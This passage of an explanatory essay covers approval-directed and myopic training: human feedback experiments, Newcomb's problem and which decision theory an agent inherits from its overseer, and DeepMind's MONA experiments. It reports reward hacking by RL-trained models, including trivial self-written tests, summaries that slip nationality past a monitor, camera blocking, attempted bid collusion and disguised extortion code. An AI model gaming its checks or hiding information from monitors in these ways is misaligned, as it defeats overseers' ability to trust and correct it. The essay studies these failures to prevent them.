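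This strongly supports Shah's claim that people give usable approval more naturally than usable rewards, but it doesn't show that their approval is always good enough for a myopic agent. In the first experiment of the longer report, a cluster of 16 of the 39 trainers tended to praise any step onto a path tile, even one leading away from the house. An agent that maximizes only the next rating would learn from them to stay on the path, but not which way to walk.

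MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, found that people's rating of a step also depends on the learner's earlier behaviour. Participants watched a dog walk to a goal three times and rated each step from −50 to 50. On the first two walks, the dog either cut through forbidden cells, took an unnecessarily long detour round them or took the best permitted route. On the third walk, it took the detour in all cases. Its first step received an average rating of 9.8 from people who had seen it cut through, −18.3 from those who had seen it take the detour, and −10.8 from those who had seen it take the best route.

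MacGlashan and colleagues propose that such ratings resemble the *advantage* of an action over the learner's current policy π,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where Q and V are the expected returns under π. Suppose the forbidden route is worth 2, the detour 5 and the best route 8. The detour then has an advantage of 5 − 2 = 3 for a dog that always cuts through and 5 − 8 = −3 for one that always takes the best route. For a dog that already takes the detour, the advantage is 0, yet people gave that dog the lowest average rating, so the formula captures their behavior only roughly. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, still treats an advantage as a better description of this kind of feedback than a reward.

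An advantage is a difference between two long-term values, so if the proposal is even roughly right, people's ratings already reflect long-term consequences, as Ngo says. But ratings that shift as the learner improves don't form the fixed function M(s, a) that his equivalence needs. They are also a problem for an agent that takes approval literally.

MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated this problem on a small wheeled robot trained with TAMER, which predicts the feedback for each action and takes the action with the highest prediction. They used many rapid rewards to teach the robot to stay still near a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. When it saw both, it correctly stayed still, and the trainer gave it a single reward. The robot then drove forward, because the reward was lower than TAMER had predicted for staying still and pulled that prediction below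 the one for driving. Their own method, COACH, treats feedback as an advantage, so any praise makes an action more likely. COACH learned five behaviors in less than two minutes each, while TAMER learned three of them. The only trainer was one of the researchers, who knew what COACH was designed to do.

People seem to have the future in mind when they compare longer stretches of behavior, too. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, give the example of two short walks towards a goal, each of which loses 2 points. One follows the best route and the other wastes its steps. If people compared only the points earned during each walk, they would have no preference between the two. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), a related earlier paper, found that real preferences better fit a model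 in which people judge how far each walk falls short of the best possible behavior. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight participants also often gave different ratings to stretches of behavior that had earned similar rewards, though these differences could partly be noise.

An action's advantage relative to the best possible behavior is Q*(s, a) − V*(s), where V*(s) is the value of the best action available. The best action always scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0. In the courier example, the phone call scores 9 − 9 = 0 and the bare apology scores 6 − 9 = −3. If an overseer's ratings had exactly this form, the maximum in Ngo's formula would always be zero, and the equivalent reward would be the rating itself. Knox and colleagues prove that the best behavior is then the same for any discount factor, so whether training is myopic makes no difference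 to the final policy.

Small errors in the ratings make myopic training and ordinary RL differ again. Suppose rereading the customer's file wastes a little time and has an advantage of −0.05, and a generous manager adds 0.1 to every rating. The phone call now gets 0.1 and rereading gets 0.05. A myopically trained assistant still makes the call because it has the higher rating. Under ordinary RL without discounting, an assistant that can reread the file without limit earns another 0.05 each time, so it does best by rereading forever and never answering the customer.

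Knox and colleagues looked for this effect in 1,080 simulated training runs, using small grid worlds and computer-generated preferences. In most runs, maximizing the total of the learned ratings worked as well as taking the highest-rated action at each step. The results differed in 75 runs, and 73 of these fitted the explanation that a loop with a positive total keeps the agent from finishing, while loops with only negative totals push it to finish. The effect could help or hurt, depending on whether finishing was the right choice.

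These results favor Shah on one kind of error, where a generous overseer raises all the ratings in a state without changing their order. They don't cover an overseer who gets the order wrong because he has misjudged where an action leads. Ngo replied that the evidence from COACH comes from tasks where the trainer already knows what the learner should do and only has to push it in that direction. The dog-training task fits this description, since every trainer could see the house.

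## Newcomb's problem and whose reasoning the agent follows

Ngo and Shah disagreed about how far people rate actions by their expected consequences. Even an overseer who always rates them that way has to decide what counts as a consequence, and decision theorists have argued about that for decades. Their standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb.

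An agent can take only an opaque box, or both that box and a transparent box that holds $1,000. A predictor has already examined the agent and forecast its choice. It put $1 million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. The agent knows all this, and knows that the predictor is right 99% of the time whichever choice an agent makes.

| Choice | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
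|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) treats the choice as evidence about the world, including parts of the world that the choice can't affect. An agent that takes one box has probably met a full one, and an agent that takes both has probably met an empty one. The expected payoffs are therefore

one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

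two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

Causal decision theory (CDT) evaluates a choice only by what it causes, and the agent's choice can't change whether the money is already in the opaque box. If p is the probability that the million is there, taking only the opaque box has an expected value of $1,000,000p, and taking both boxes has an expected value of $1,000,000p + $1,000, so CDT recommends taking both whatever p is.

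With these payoffs, EDT favours one box, and so conflicts with CDT, as soon as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that a predictor could reach that accuracy using ordinary statistical patterns in human behaviour, and that people facing such a predictor should take both boxes. He thinks near-perfect prediction would require simulating the person's thoughts. Someone deciding then couldn't tell whether they were the original or the simulation, and the simulation's choice determines what goes in the box, so Neal concludes that even CDT recommends one box in that case.

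Defenders of one-boxing point out that one-boxers end up richer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, causal theorists reply that the problem rewards irrational people. They can also accept that it is sensible, before the prediction, to cultivate a disposition to take one box, while insisting that taking both is rational once the contents are fixed. This concession matters for AI because a designer often chooses an agent's dispositions before anybody predicts its behaviour. A designer who accepts CDT might therefore prefer not to build an agent that follows it.

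### Two decision theories in one system

An approval-directed agent and its overseer could give different answers to Newcomb's problem. In *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, Caspar Oesterheld (2019) worked out whose answer prevails.

In his model, the agent takes an action a. The overseer sees the action and may also make an observation o of the world. The overseer has private information k about how to score, for example about values that the designer couldn't write into the agent's program. He then gives a rating R, which is his estimate of U, a measure of how good the whole history of the world is.

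An evidential overseer gives the rating

R = E[U | a, o, k],

the value he expects given everything he has learned, including the action. A causal overseer gives

R = E[U | do(a), o, k].

Judea Pearl's notation do(a) means that something outside the situation sets the action to a. The action then has its usual effects but is no longer evidence about its own causes, such as the state of mind the predictor examined.

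The agent also has to estimate the rating it will get for each action. An evidential agent maximizes E[R | a] and a causal agent maximizes E[R | do(a)].

An overseer who accepts causal decision theory, and wants the agent to choose accordingly, has to give the higher rating to the choice that he believes made much less money. Suppose he thought beforehand that the agent was equally likely to take one box or two, and then sees only that it took both. He now believes that it probably made just $1,000, and his best estimate is $11,000. If it had taken one box, his best estimate would have been $990,000. Causal theorists accept these estimates but don't think they should guide the choice. But the agent chooses according to the overseer's ratings, so honest estimates would teach it to take one box. To teach it to take both, which he considers rational, he has to rate as if the action were no evidence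 about what is in the opaque box. That gives ratings of 500,000 for one box and 501,000 for two.

### When the overseer sees the money

The agent's decision theory settles its behaviour if the following equations hold for every action, observation and piece of private information:

E[U | a, o, k] = E[U | o, k]

E[U | do(a), o, k] = E[U | o, k].

In words, once the overseer has made his observation, knowing the action tells him nothing more about U. This is true in Newcomb's problem if he sees how much money the agent has made and cares only about that. If he sees that the agent made $1,000, he gives a rating of 1,000 whichever decision theory he holds.

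Both equations have the same right-hand side, so an evidential overseer and a causal one give identical ratings. Those ratings follow the real payoff, and the agent predicts the payoff in its own way. Averaged over everything the overseer might observe, an evidential agent expects a rating of

E[R | a] = E[E[U | a, o, k] | a] = E[U | a].

The last step uses the law of total expectation, which implies that nobody can expect further evidence to move their estimate in a particular direction. If an overseer will learn something that is equally likely to make his rating 0.2 or 0.8, the estimate beforehand is already 0.5. The same law holds for probabilities calculated with do(a), so a causal agent expects a rating of E[U | do(a)]. With a 99% accurate predictor, the evidential agent compares 990,000 for one box with 11,000 for both, and takes one. The causal agent calculates that taking both boxes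 yields 1,000 more, so it takes both even if its overseer is a convinced one-boxer.

### When the overseer knows only the choice

The overseer's theory settles the behaviour if his observation adds nothing to what the action tells him:

E[U | a, o, k] = E[U | a, k]

E[U | do(a), o, k] = E[U | do(a), k].

Oesterheld's example is a version of Newcomb's problem in which somebody secretly invests the winnings in whatever the utility function values, so the overseer never sees them. Another example is a choice that correlates with the choices of similar agents in distant places the overseer can't observe.

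The rating now depends only on the action and on k. The action has no effect on k and is no evidence about it, so the agent's expected rating for an action is an average over k with the same weights under either theory:

E[R | a] = E[R | do(a)].

For an evidential overseer this average equals E[U | a], and for a causal one it equals E[U | do(a)]. Any view the agent holds about what is in the opaque box doesn't affect its rating. If the overseer is evidential, the agent is rated 990,000 for taking one box and 11,000 for taking both, so even a causal agent takes one box, because that choice causes the higher rating. If the overseer is causal, even an evidential agent takes both boxes, because the rating is 501,000 for both and 500,000 for one.

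The results for all eight combinations are as follows.

| Agent | Overseer | Overseer sees the money | Overseer knows only the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Causal | Two boxes | Two boxes |
| Causal | Evidential | Two boxes | One box |
| Evidential | Causal | One box | Two boxes |
| Evidential | Evidential | One box | One box |

An agent rated only on its actions inherits the overseer's way of reasoning about consequences, including his errors. In Newcomb's problem, people disagree about what those errors are.

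The result limits Christiano's argument in *Abstract approval-direction* that designers needn't settle on a decision theory in advance. If the overseer rates the action alone, the agent follows the overseer's decision theory, which Oesterheld says Christiano had already noticed but not proved. If the overseer waits for the payoff, however, the agent follows whatever theory the designers built into it. Christiano's suggestion that Hugh could rate with hindsight therefore weakens his own case against locking in early decisions.

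Oesterheld therefore advises designers who want to leave these questions to the overseer to have him give each rating before he observes anything new about the world. The ratings are then less accurate, and the agent may learn more slowly. If the overseer will base his ratings on both the action and its results, Oesterheld recommends making sure that he and the agent follow the same decision theory.

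### Occasional checks

Oesterheld proves his results only for the two extremes, and real overseers will often fall between them. Intermediate cases can favor one extreme over the other, as a simple example that is not in his paper shows. Suppose the overseer looks at the money with probability w and otherwise rates only the choice, and the agent can't tell in advance which the overseer will do.

With an evidential agent and a causal overseer, the agent's expected advantage from taking one box is

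979,000w − 1,000(1 − w).

This is positive once w exceeds 1/980, so an overseer who wants his causal reasoning to prevail can look at the money only about once in a thousand times. With a causal agent and an evidential overseer, the advantage of taking one box is 979,000(1 − w) − 1,000w, so the overseer can look 99.8% of the time and still get the choice he wants. In both cases the evidential party prevails for nearly all values of w, because it sees $979,000 at stake and the causal party sees only $1,000. Other payoffs would move the thresholds, but a small amount of outcome dependence can change whose theory the agent follows.

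### What the result assumes

Oesterheld assumes that the overseer rates actions only by the expected value of their results. He notes that an overseer could instead reward an action for its own sake, as the shop's manager does when he rejects a receipt because it is forged. Such an overseer doesn't need either decision theory.

The overseer must also know everything the agent knows. Suppose the agent has seen the million in the opaque box. Both theories now recommend taking both boxes, since the choice is no longer evidence about whether the million is there. But an evidential overseer who doesn't know what the agent saw still rates taking one box at 990,000 and taking both at 11,000, so the agent takes one box and leaves a certain $1,000 behind. Hugh has the same difficulty when Arthur has read far more documents than he has.

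The agent must also know how the overseer rates actions. Yudkowsky's worry about mispredicted approval, as Christiano reports it on Arbital, included systems that learn a slightly wrong version of people's decision theory. Christiano replied that a person would easily spot the bad prediction, but this reply is less help in Newcomb's problem. If the overseer follows evidential decision theory and the agent wrongly thinks he follows causal decision theory, it will predict that he prefers taking both boxes, and many philosophers would find that prediction reasonable.

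The remaining assumptions are more technical. The proofs cover a single decision, though that decision may be the choice of a whole policy. Actions, observations and utilities can take only finitely many values. Both parties must calculate some form of expected utility, or the law of total expectation doesn't apply. The model also leaves out correlations that don't come from causes. For example, the outputs of two copies of a program would remain correlated even for someone who knew their shared code. Oesterheld expects the results to extend to such cases, perhaps by treating the program's abstract output as a common cause of what both copies do. But he proves this only for theories that redefine causation in that way. The gap matters because he thinks AI will make Newcomb-like problems more common because it is easy to copy.

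### Agents that have to learn

The model starts with an agent that already understands its situation and follows a known decision theory. Most agents have to learn, and it isn't obvious which theory a learning agent will end up following.

One simple way to learn is to repeat actions that have been followed by high rewards. Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*, shows that this produces evidential behaviour. An agent that played Newcomb's problem many times against the 99% predictor and saw its winnings would find that one-boxing had paid $990,000 on average and two-boxing $11,000.

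Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, reached a different answer for a different predictor. Theirs knows the agent's policy but not which option it will pick on a given occasion. If the agent takes one box with probability q, its expected rewards are

one box: 10q

two boxes: 10q + 5(1 − q) + 5q = 10q + 5.

Always taking one box earns 10 and always taking two earns 5, so the best policy is to take one. But at any fixed q, an agent that compares the two actions finds that two-boxing pays 5 more, and shifts towards it. Bell and colleagues prove that agents which learn the values of actions in this way can settle only on a *ratifiable* policy, meaning one that takes only actions that are best given that the agent follows that policy. In their version of Newcomb's problem, always taking both boxes is the only ratifiable policy when the agent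 keeps exploring. In some other problems, the agent never settles on a policy.

These results make it harder to rely on the agent's decision theory when the overseer watches the payoff, though they don't contradict Oesterheld's model, which leaves learning out. The same learning algorithm can act like a one-boxer or a two-boxer depending on what the predictor can access, and a designer may not know which to expect. If the overseer instead gives each choice its own fixed rating, the agent only has to learn which rating is higher.

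Evidential reasoning can also undermine myopic training over a series of decisions. *Open Problems with Myopia* warns that an agent that cares only about its present reward might still act to benefit other time steps if it reasons that its counterparts at those steps will choose as it does. The earlier example of the false note in the customer's file can illustrate this, using the same invented rewards. Suppose the assistant writes a note about a new complaint each morning, earning 1 if the note is accurate and 0 if it is false. It then opens yesterday's file and replies to that customer, earning 10 if yesterday's note is false and 5 if it is accurate. The assistant cares only about today's total.

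A causal assistant writes an accurate note, because nothing it writes today can change yesterday's file. An evidential assistant believes that yesterday's copy of itself almost certainly made the same choice it is about to make. It expects 0 + 10 from a false note and 1 + 5 from an accurate one, so it falsifies the file every morning, even with γ = 0. If an overseer rated each note as the assistant wrote it and counted only what that note could cause, the accurate note would be rated higher by 1. Either kind of assistant would then write the accurate note.

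## Google DeepMind's experiments with step-by-step approval

Ngo and Shah argued mostly about hypothetical agents, but five years later Shah, Farquhar and five colleagues trained real ones. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), trains each action only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of its future usefulness. They compared MONA with ordinary RL on three tasks, each designed so that an agent could score well by cheating over more than one step.

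### What each method maximizes

In state sₜ, ordinary RL trains the agent to take the action aₜ that maximizes

R(sₜ, aₜ) + E[γR(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) + γ²R(sₜ₊₂, aₜ₊₂) + …],

where the sum runs to the end of the episode. MONA replaces the later rewards with the overseer's approval, A, and trains the agent to maximize

R(sₜ, aₜ) + A(sₜ, aₜ).

The approval can come from a hand-written rule, human scores or a model trained on human preferences. It can also come from a research project that takes far longer than the action, as long as nobody uses the action's actual outcome to decide the approval. The agent may explain its action before the overseer rates it, though this gives the agent another way to mislead the overseer.

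Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about what each kind of agent has a reason to influence. An agent has a *control incentive* on something if it could score higher by controlling that thing directly. In a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, the agent has a control incentive on X if a chain of arrows runs from its action through X to something it is trained to maximize.

Let sᵢ be the state that action aᵢ brings about. Under ordinary RL, every later reward rⱼ lies at the end of a chain

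aᵢ → sᵢ → sᵢ₊₁ → … → sⱼ → rⱼ,

so the agent has a control incentive on every later state and reward. A MONA agent is trained on only two quantities, and the chains that reach them are short: aᵢ → sᵢ → R and aᵢ → sᵢ → A. It has a control incentive on sᵢ, on its immediate reward and on its approval, but on no later state or reward. In the example of the false note in a customer's file, the assistant therefore has no incentive to control the next day's payoff.

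Even when the theorem holds, the agent has an incentive to influence A, so it may still try to make the overseer think an action is better than it is. The theorem also depends on the diagram having no arrow from later states to A, and there would be one if the overseer waited to see what happened before rating the action.

### One step better than the expert

A second theorem compares MONA with imitation. Suppose an expert follows a policy π, and the approval of an action equals the total that the expert would go on to earn after it. Without discounting, the MONA agent then maximizes

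R(s, a) + E[V_π(s′)] = Q_π(s, a),

the total to expect from taking action a now and letting the expert carry on. The theorem says that in every state the MONA agent earns at least as much on average as the expert:

V_MONA(s) ≥ V_π(s).

The expert's own action is always one of the options, so the best option is worth at least as much as his. By the policy improvement theorem, switching to the best option in every state can't lower the total.

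The following numbers are invented. An expert chooses among three first actions and always takes a.

| First action | Total if the expert continues | Highest possible total |
|---|---|---|
| a | 5 | 5 |
| b | 7 | 7 |
| c | 2 | 20, using an exploit the expert would never use |

An imitator takes a because the expert does. A MONA agent compares the totals in the middle column and takes b. An ordinary RL agent compares the totals in the last column and takes c. Farquhar and colleagues describe imitation as a "0-step" improvement on the expert and MONA as a 1-step improvement, while ordinary RL optimizes to the end and isn't tied to any expert.

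The guarantee covers the recorded reward, which may not match what anyone wants. It also offers less protection if the expert might use the exploit by accident. If he would use it with probability p after c, then c is worth 2 + 18p to the MONA agent, which prefers c to b when p exceeds 5/18, or about 28%.

The expert must also stay the same. Suppose the exploit is a single action that gives an immediate reward of 20. A MONA agent that somehow reached the state after c would use it, since myopic training doesn't discourage immediate rewards. If the overseer then rated c by how this agent, rather than the expert, would continue, he would value c at 20, and the next round of training would teach the agent to choose c. Two rounds of one-step improvement would then have produced the same behavior as ordinary RL. The overseer of Ngo's novelist faced a similar choice between imagining how an honest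 writer would continue the book and predicting how the agent would.

### Tests that are easy to pass

In the first experiment, a language model first reads a short programming problem and writes ten tests, each with an input and the output a correct program should give. It then writes the program. Its reward for the second step is the share of its own tests that the program passes, minus a penalty for length. The task represents situations where people can't fully judge an AI's work and rely on the AI for part of the evaluation.

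The approval came from a separate copy of the model, which training left unchanged. This copy rated whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests together covered the problem. Both methods used the same ratings and rewards, and differed only in whether the reward for the program also counted towards the tests.

Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, on 649 problems and kept 500 others for evaluation. They ran each method with ten random seeds. The model was already good at such problems, so to leave room for improvement, they told it in the prompt that it was a bad programmer who should write an incorrect solution. They think this instruction subtly affected what the model explored and learned.

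Ordinary RL earned more reward in training than MONA but produced worse programs. After 300 to 400 training steps, both models were making fewer obvious mistakes, but the ordinary RL model was already writing narrower tests. One problem was to write a program that capitalizes the first and last letter of every word in a text. The ordinary RL model tested single words and an empty text, while the MONA model also tested whole sentences and single letters.

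By about 500 steps, the model trained by ordinary RL typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a list-sorting problem, its test used the numbers 1 to 5, already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. Later it settled on programs that return a constant. The MONA model wrote a program that sorted the list. It earned less reward in training, but its programs did better on high-quality tests the researchers had held back.

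A rough calculation shows why. The rating of the tests counts a tenth as much as the reward for the program. Suppose, ignoring the length penalty, that thorough and trivial tests both get the full rating of 0.1, but the program then passes 70% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. Under ordinary RL, the total reward is 0.8 with thorough tests and 1.1 with trivial ones, so the model learns to write trivial tests. Under MONA, only the rating counts when the model is trained to write tests, and it is 0.1 either way, so the model has no incentive to prefer trivial tests.

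MONA therefore gave the model no reason to write either trivial or thorough tests. The variety in its tests probably came largely from habits it had before training. A model that already wrote trivial tests might have kept writing them unless the overseer also rated coverage.

### Loan decisions and a monitor that saw nothing

The second experiment tests whether a model learns to slip information past a monitor. The model reads an invented application for a $5,000 loan and writes a summary of the relevant facts. It then accepts or rejects the application using only the summary. The model isn't supposed to consider the applicant's nationality, and another copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash penalizes any summary that mentions or hints at it.

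The researchers built the data to make cheating worthwhile. The "correct" decision matches the applicant's nationality in every case, but matches whether their income exceeds their expenses in only 70% of cases. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one costs 1, so a model that ignores nationality can earn at most

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

on average. A much higher score means that information about nationality is getting through.

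Ordinary RL reached a nearly perfect score in five runs with different seeds, and MONA reached about 0.4. The monitor's penalties were below 0.002 for both, on a scale from 0 to 1. The summaries written under ordinary RL conveyed nationality indirectly, and the monitor didn't detect it. To confirm this, Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality in each application. The score of the model trained by ordinary RL fell sharply, while the MONA model's hardly changed.

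One experiment suggests that the penalty did not teach the model to hide what it was doing. The researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, rewarding the model for mentioning nationality, and the results were much the same. They think the model was reluctant to mention nationality even before this training, so it found an indirect route whether or not anyone penalized the direct one. The pressure to use nationality came from the reward for the decision, and MONA kept that reward from shaping the summary.

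The researchers also tested whether the cheating really took two steps by giving the summaries to an untrained copy of the model and comparing its decisions with the trained model's. Early in ordinary RL, the two did almost equally well, so the summaries were steering even the untrained copy towards the rewarded decision. Later the trained model did much better, which suggests that it had learned to use hints in its own summaries. MONA prevented both kinds of cheating, because the reward for each came only after the summary was finished.

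### Blocking the camera

Tasks with many steps weren't practical with language models, so Farquhar and colleagues studied longer plans in a gridworld, a simulated 4-by-4 board. An agent has to push one of two boxes into a hole in the corner. The episode ends when a camera detects a box going into the hole. The agent earns 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 points for each step, up to a limit of 50 steps.

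The agent can cheat by pushing a box into the camera's line of sight and then pushing both boxes into the hole. The reward for the second box offsets the penalty for up to 100 extra steps, twice as many as an episode allows, so cheating is worthwhile whenever the agent has time for it. To determine the approval, the researchers calculated the value of each state to an agent that pushes in only one box, as intended.

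This task let the researchers vary the *optimization horizon*, M, which is the number of steps whose rewards count towards an action. MONA has M = 1, and ordinary RL counts every step in the episode. Unlike a discount factor, a horizon cuts off later rewards completely. With M = 5, the next five rewards count in full and later ones are ignored, while with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward 20 steps away still counts for about 12% of its value.

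With accurate approval and a horizon of M = 1, the agent pushed in one box and stopped. As the horizon grew, the agent blocked the camera from more of its starting positions. The researchers then added random noise to the approval to represent an overseer with poor foresight. With this noise, the agent failed more often at short horizons and needed a longer one to do well. Even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without cheating.

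Without any approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task at all. However, it cheated less than it did with very noisy approval, so poor judgments about an action's future value can be less safe than no such judgments.

In another version, the agent needed one, two or three boxes to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before cheating appeared. A designer who knew how long the shortest cheat was could use this to choose a horizon, but in practice designers won't know, so they have to guess conservatively.

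Farquhar and colleagues calculated these results exactly, using a table of states and actions. They also trained neural networks, with ten runs for each method. Ordinary RL learned to block the camera, while MONA learned the intended behavior. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) reports that the cheating rate in Farquhar and colleagues' released data was 91.5% for ordinary RL and zero for MONA.

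MONA could have prevented the cheating either by keeping the agent from ever trying the cheat or by not reinforcing it when the agent did. To separate the two, the researchers started MONA from a policy that always blocked the camera. The agent unlearned the cheat and learned the intended behavior in about as many steps as it had needed from scratch. They ran this three times with similar results. Because this agent had plenty of experience with cheating, the result is good evidence that MONA changes the incentive, at least when the approval is accurate.

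The researchers also ran a language-model task that they left out of the main results, and it produced no useful comparison between ordinary RL and MONA. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary RL to teach them to take turns winning for a penny, and MONA to teach them to compete. The agents tried ways to collude, including hiding information in the size of their bids, but under both methods they ended up bidding up to their limits. The researchers suspect that the more complicated training caused this.

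The experiments support the main claim well, since not passing rewards back to earlier steps prevented cheating that otherwise appeared reliably with identical feedback. They provide much less evidence about how useful a MONA agent would be on ordinary work. The language-model tasks had only two steps, and the researchers had chosen all three tasks because cheating on them increased the reward. Shah later explained that they had tried more realistic settings but found it very hard to get any multi-step RL working on language models at the time.

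### Rating steps and still passing rewards back

MONA resembles process supervision, in which a person or a model rates each step of an answer instead of only the final result. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes a common version for mathematical reasoning. A *process reward model* estimates the probability q that a step is correct, given the problem and the steps so far, and the step's reward is

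rₜ = ln q.

A step that is certainly correct earns 0, and one with a 50% chance of being correct earns about −0.69. These ratings help training because they show where a long solution went wrong, which a single mark at the end can't do.

Developers usually combine these ratings with ordinary RL, which still credits each step with the rewards that come after it. The agent then learns a process that looks good and leads to a high final score. If an undesired strategy can do both, process supervision doesn't remove the incentive to use it. In DeepMind's experiments, the ordinary-RL models all cheated despite receiving step-by-step ratings.

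| Method | Does anyone rate individual steps? | Do later rewards count towards earlier steps? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL on the final result | No | Yes |
| Process supervision with ordinary RL | Yes | Yes |
| MONA | Yes | No |

Passing ratings back to earlier steps can also cause problems. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes a language model trained on the sum of its step ratings. The "thinking" steps in its answers received high ratings, so it learned to write only thinking steps and never solved the problem. As an invented example, if a thinking step gets 0.8 and a solution step gets 0.9, ten thinking steps add up to 8, while a complete three-step solution adds up to only 2.7. Myopic training would favor the solution step at each point because it compares the individual ratings, 0.9 and 0.8.

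If the thinking step got 0.95, however, myopic training would also favor it every time. MONA doesn't address this kind of error, where a single step is rated wrongly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* similarly warns that if a process reward model rewards steps that look plausible instead of valid ones, the trained model may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

*Stop Summation* proposes crediting each step with the lowest rating from that point onwards, instead of the sum of those ratings, which removes the reward for adding more steps. But the lowest rating may belong to a later step, so an agent can still gain by using an early step to influence how someone will rate a later one.

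### Hacks and strategies that MONA can't reach

Single-step reward hacking remains possible in the test-writing task. The model can write a program that recognizes each of its ten test inputs and returns the expected output, without solving the problem. This requires no help from the first step. The penalty for long programs discouraged this particular trick, but only because someone thought to include it.

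Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend steps too small for the agent to do unacceptable damage in any one of them. A weak agent can take long steps, but they admit that an agent far more capable than people might need very short ones to be safe, and nobody knows how short they would have to be.

MONA also excludes good strategies that the overseer can't recognize. Their example is move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, which top players took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. An overseer who shared the players' first impression would have rated the move low, and myopic training would have discouraged it. In the example of the expert, the 20 that follows action c could just as well come from a brilliant idea as from an exploit, and MONA would avoid action c either way.

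In Go, giving up such moves has no safety benefit, because the rules define winning exactly, so a surprising move that wins is a good move. But when the reward only approximates what people want, a surprising plan with a high score might be brilliant or a hack. Farquhar and colleagues argue that people often won't be able to tell which, or even notice that the question arises.

MONA also doesn't guarantee that the agent won't carry out a multi-step hack. An agent that looks less far ahead doesn't always find fewer long-term strategies. Suppose an agent chooses between two paths of three steps. The first gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and the second gives −1, 10 and −100. A one-step agent takes the first path and ends up with 91. A two-step agent compares the totals for the first two steps, −9 and 9, so it takes the second path and ends up with −91. Farquhar and colleagues use an example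 with the same totals to explain why they can't prove that a shorter horizon rules out longer hacks.

A myopic agent can reach a hack by luck in the same way. If the shop's manager happens to like short notes, the assistant may learn to leave out the delivery option, and the next day it may find that the gap in the file lets it refuse a refund. Farquhar and colleagues consider such accidents much less dangerous than a training process that searches for hacks, because harmful plans that look good at every step are hard to find by chance.

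Myopic training removes a reason to scheme, but it leaves the gap Ngo had pointed out, which is that a model may have acquired goals of its own that its training never directly rewarded. Byrnes, in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, gives a reason to expect this even under MONA. (He was discussing a proposal that Holden Karnofsky had explained to him, and later added "MONA" to the title because the idea was the same.) To predict an overseer's ratings, an AI has to form expectations about the future, since the overseer does too. Byrnes thinks the AI will probably come to care about some of the results it expects. As long as caring about them also helps it earn good ratings, training strengthens the tendency. Those two aims might conflict only when the AI sees a chance to escape its overseers, and by then a low rating would come too late.

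### Whether the cost is worth paying

Byrnes grants that the method solves one narrow problem, which is that people could gradually train an AI to seek power without anyone noticing. His main objection is that a highly capable AI trained this way might be unable to do anything important.

He asks the reader to imagine an employee who believes, while writing each email, that the world will end just before it is sent, and that the boss will then judge the email on its own. The employee cares only about how good the next step looks, not whether the project succeeds. Real employees are never this short-sighted, however little they care about the company, because they know they will see the boss again.

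Suppose this employee is designing an airplane and proposes asking a supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel bolts. The boss has to pick this question out of perhaps a million similar ones as the one that moves the project forward, not just confirm that it is reasonable, because the employee isn't trying to move the project forward. Byrnes thinks she could do that only by repeating much of the work that led up to the question.

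Requests to gather information are even harder to evaluate. If the AI asks for $225 to buy a laser safety standard because it is unsure of a rule, the overseer can't tell whether it is unsure. The AI learns to make requests that look like they would resolve its confusion, but they may not. Byrnes had in mind a future AI that learns somewhat like a human brain, and he warns that his conclusions may not apply to language models.

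Shah is more optimistic about everyday tasks. In an online discussion of the paper, he considered an agent that books a restaurant table by clicking through a website. An inattentive overseer might approve a click on the menu instead of the booking page. At the next step, the overseer can see the mistake and approve going back. Shah expects the agent to waste a click sometimes but still book the table. He would also let the overseer see the immediate result of each click, which he considers safe and likely to prevent many silly errors.

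This answers part of Byrnes's objection. An overseer who follows the task has much of the context that the boss in his objection lacks, and almost any mistake on a website is easy to undo. Designing an airplane offers neither advantage, and neither side had evidence from a task that large.

Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of 2025 because they thought the harm those systems could do was limited. They thought developers should first put more effort into monitoring for reward hacking and fixing it when they find it. This advice becomes weaker as models become more capable and an undetected hack can do more damage.

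The DeepMind researchers make an exception for a developer who can't accept even a low rate of disguised failures and doesn't trust the monitor to catch them all. They imagine an agent that is told to make money and discovers email extortion, which a scan of its outgoing code catches. If the developer then uses the scan as a penalty in ordinary RL, the agent may learn to disguise the code. The researchers compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. A MONA agent would have no reason to learn the disguise, because a disguised program doesn't look any more useful to the overseer than a plain one.

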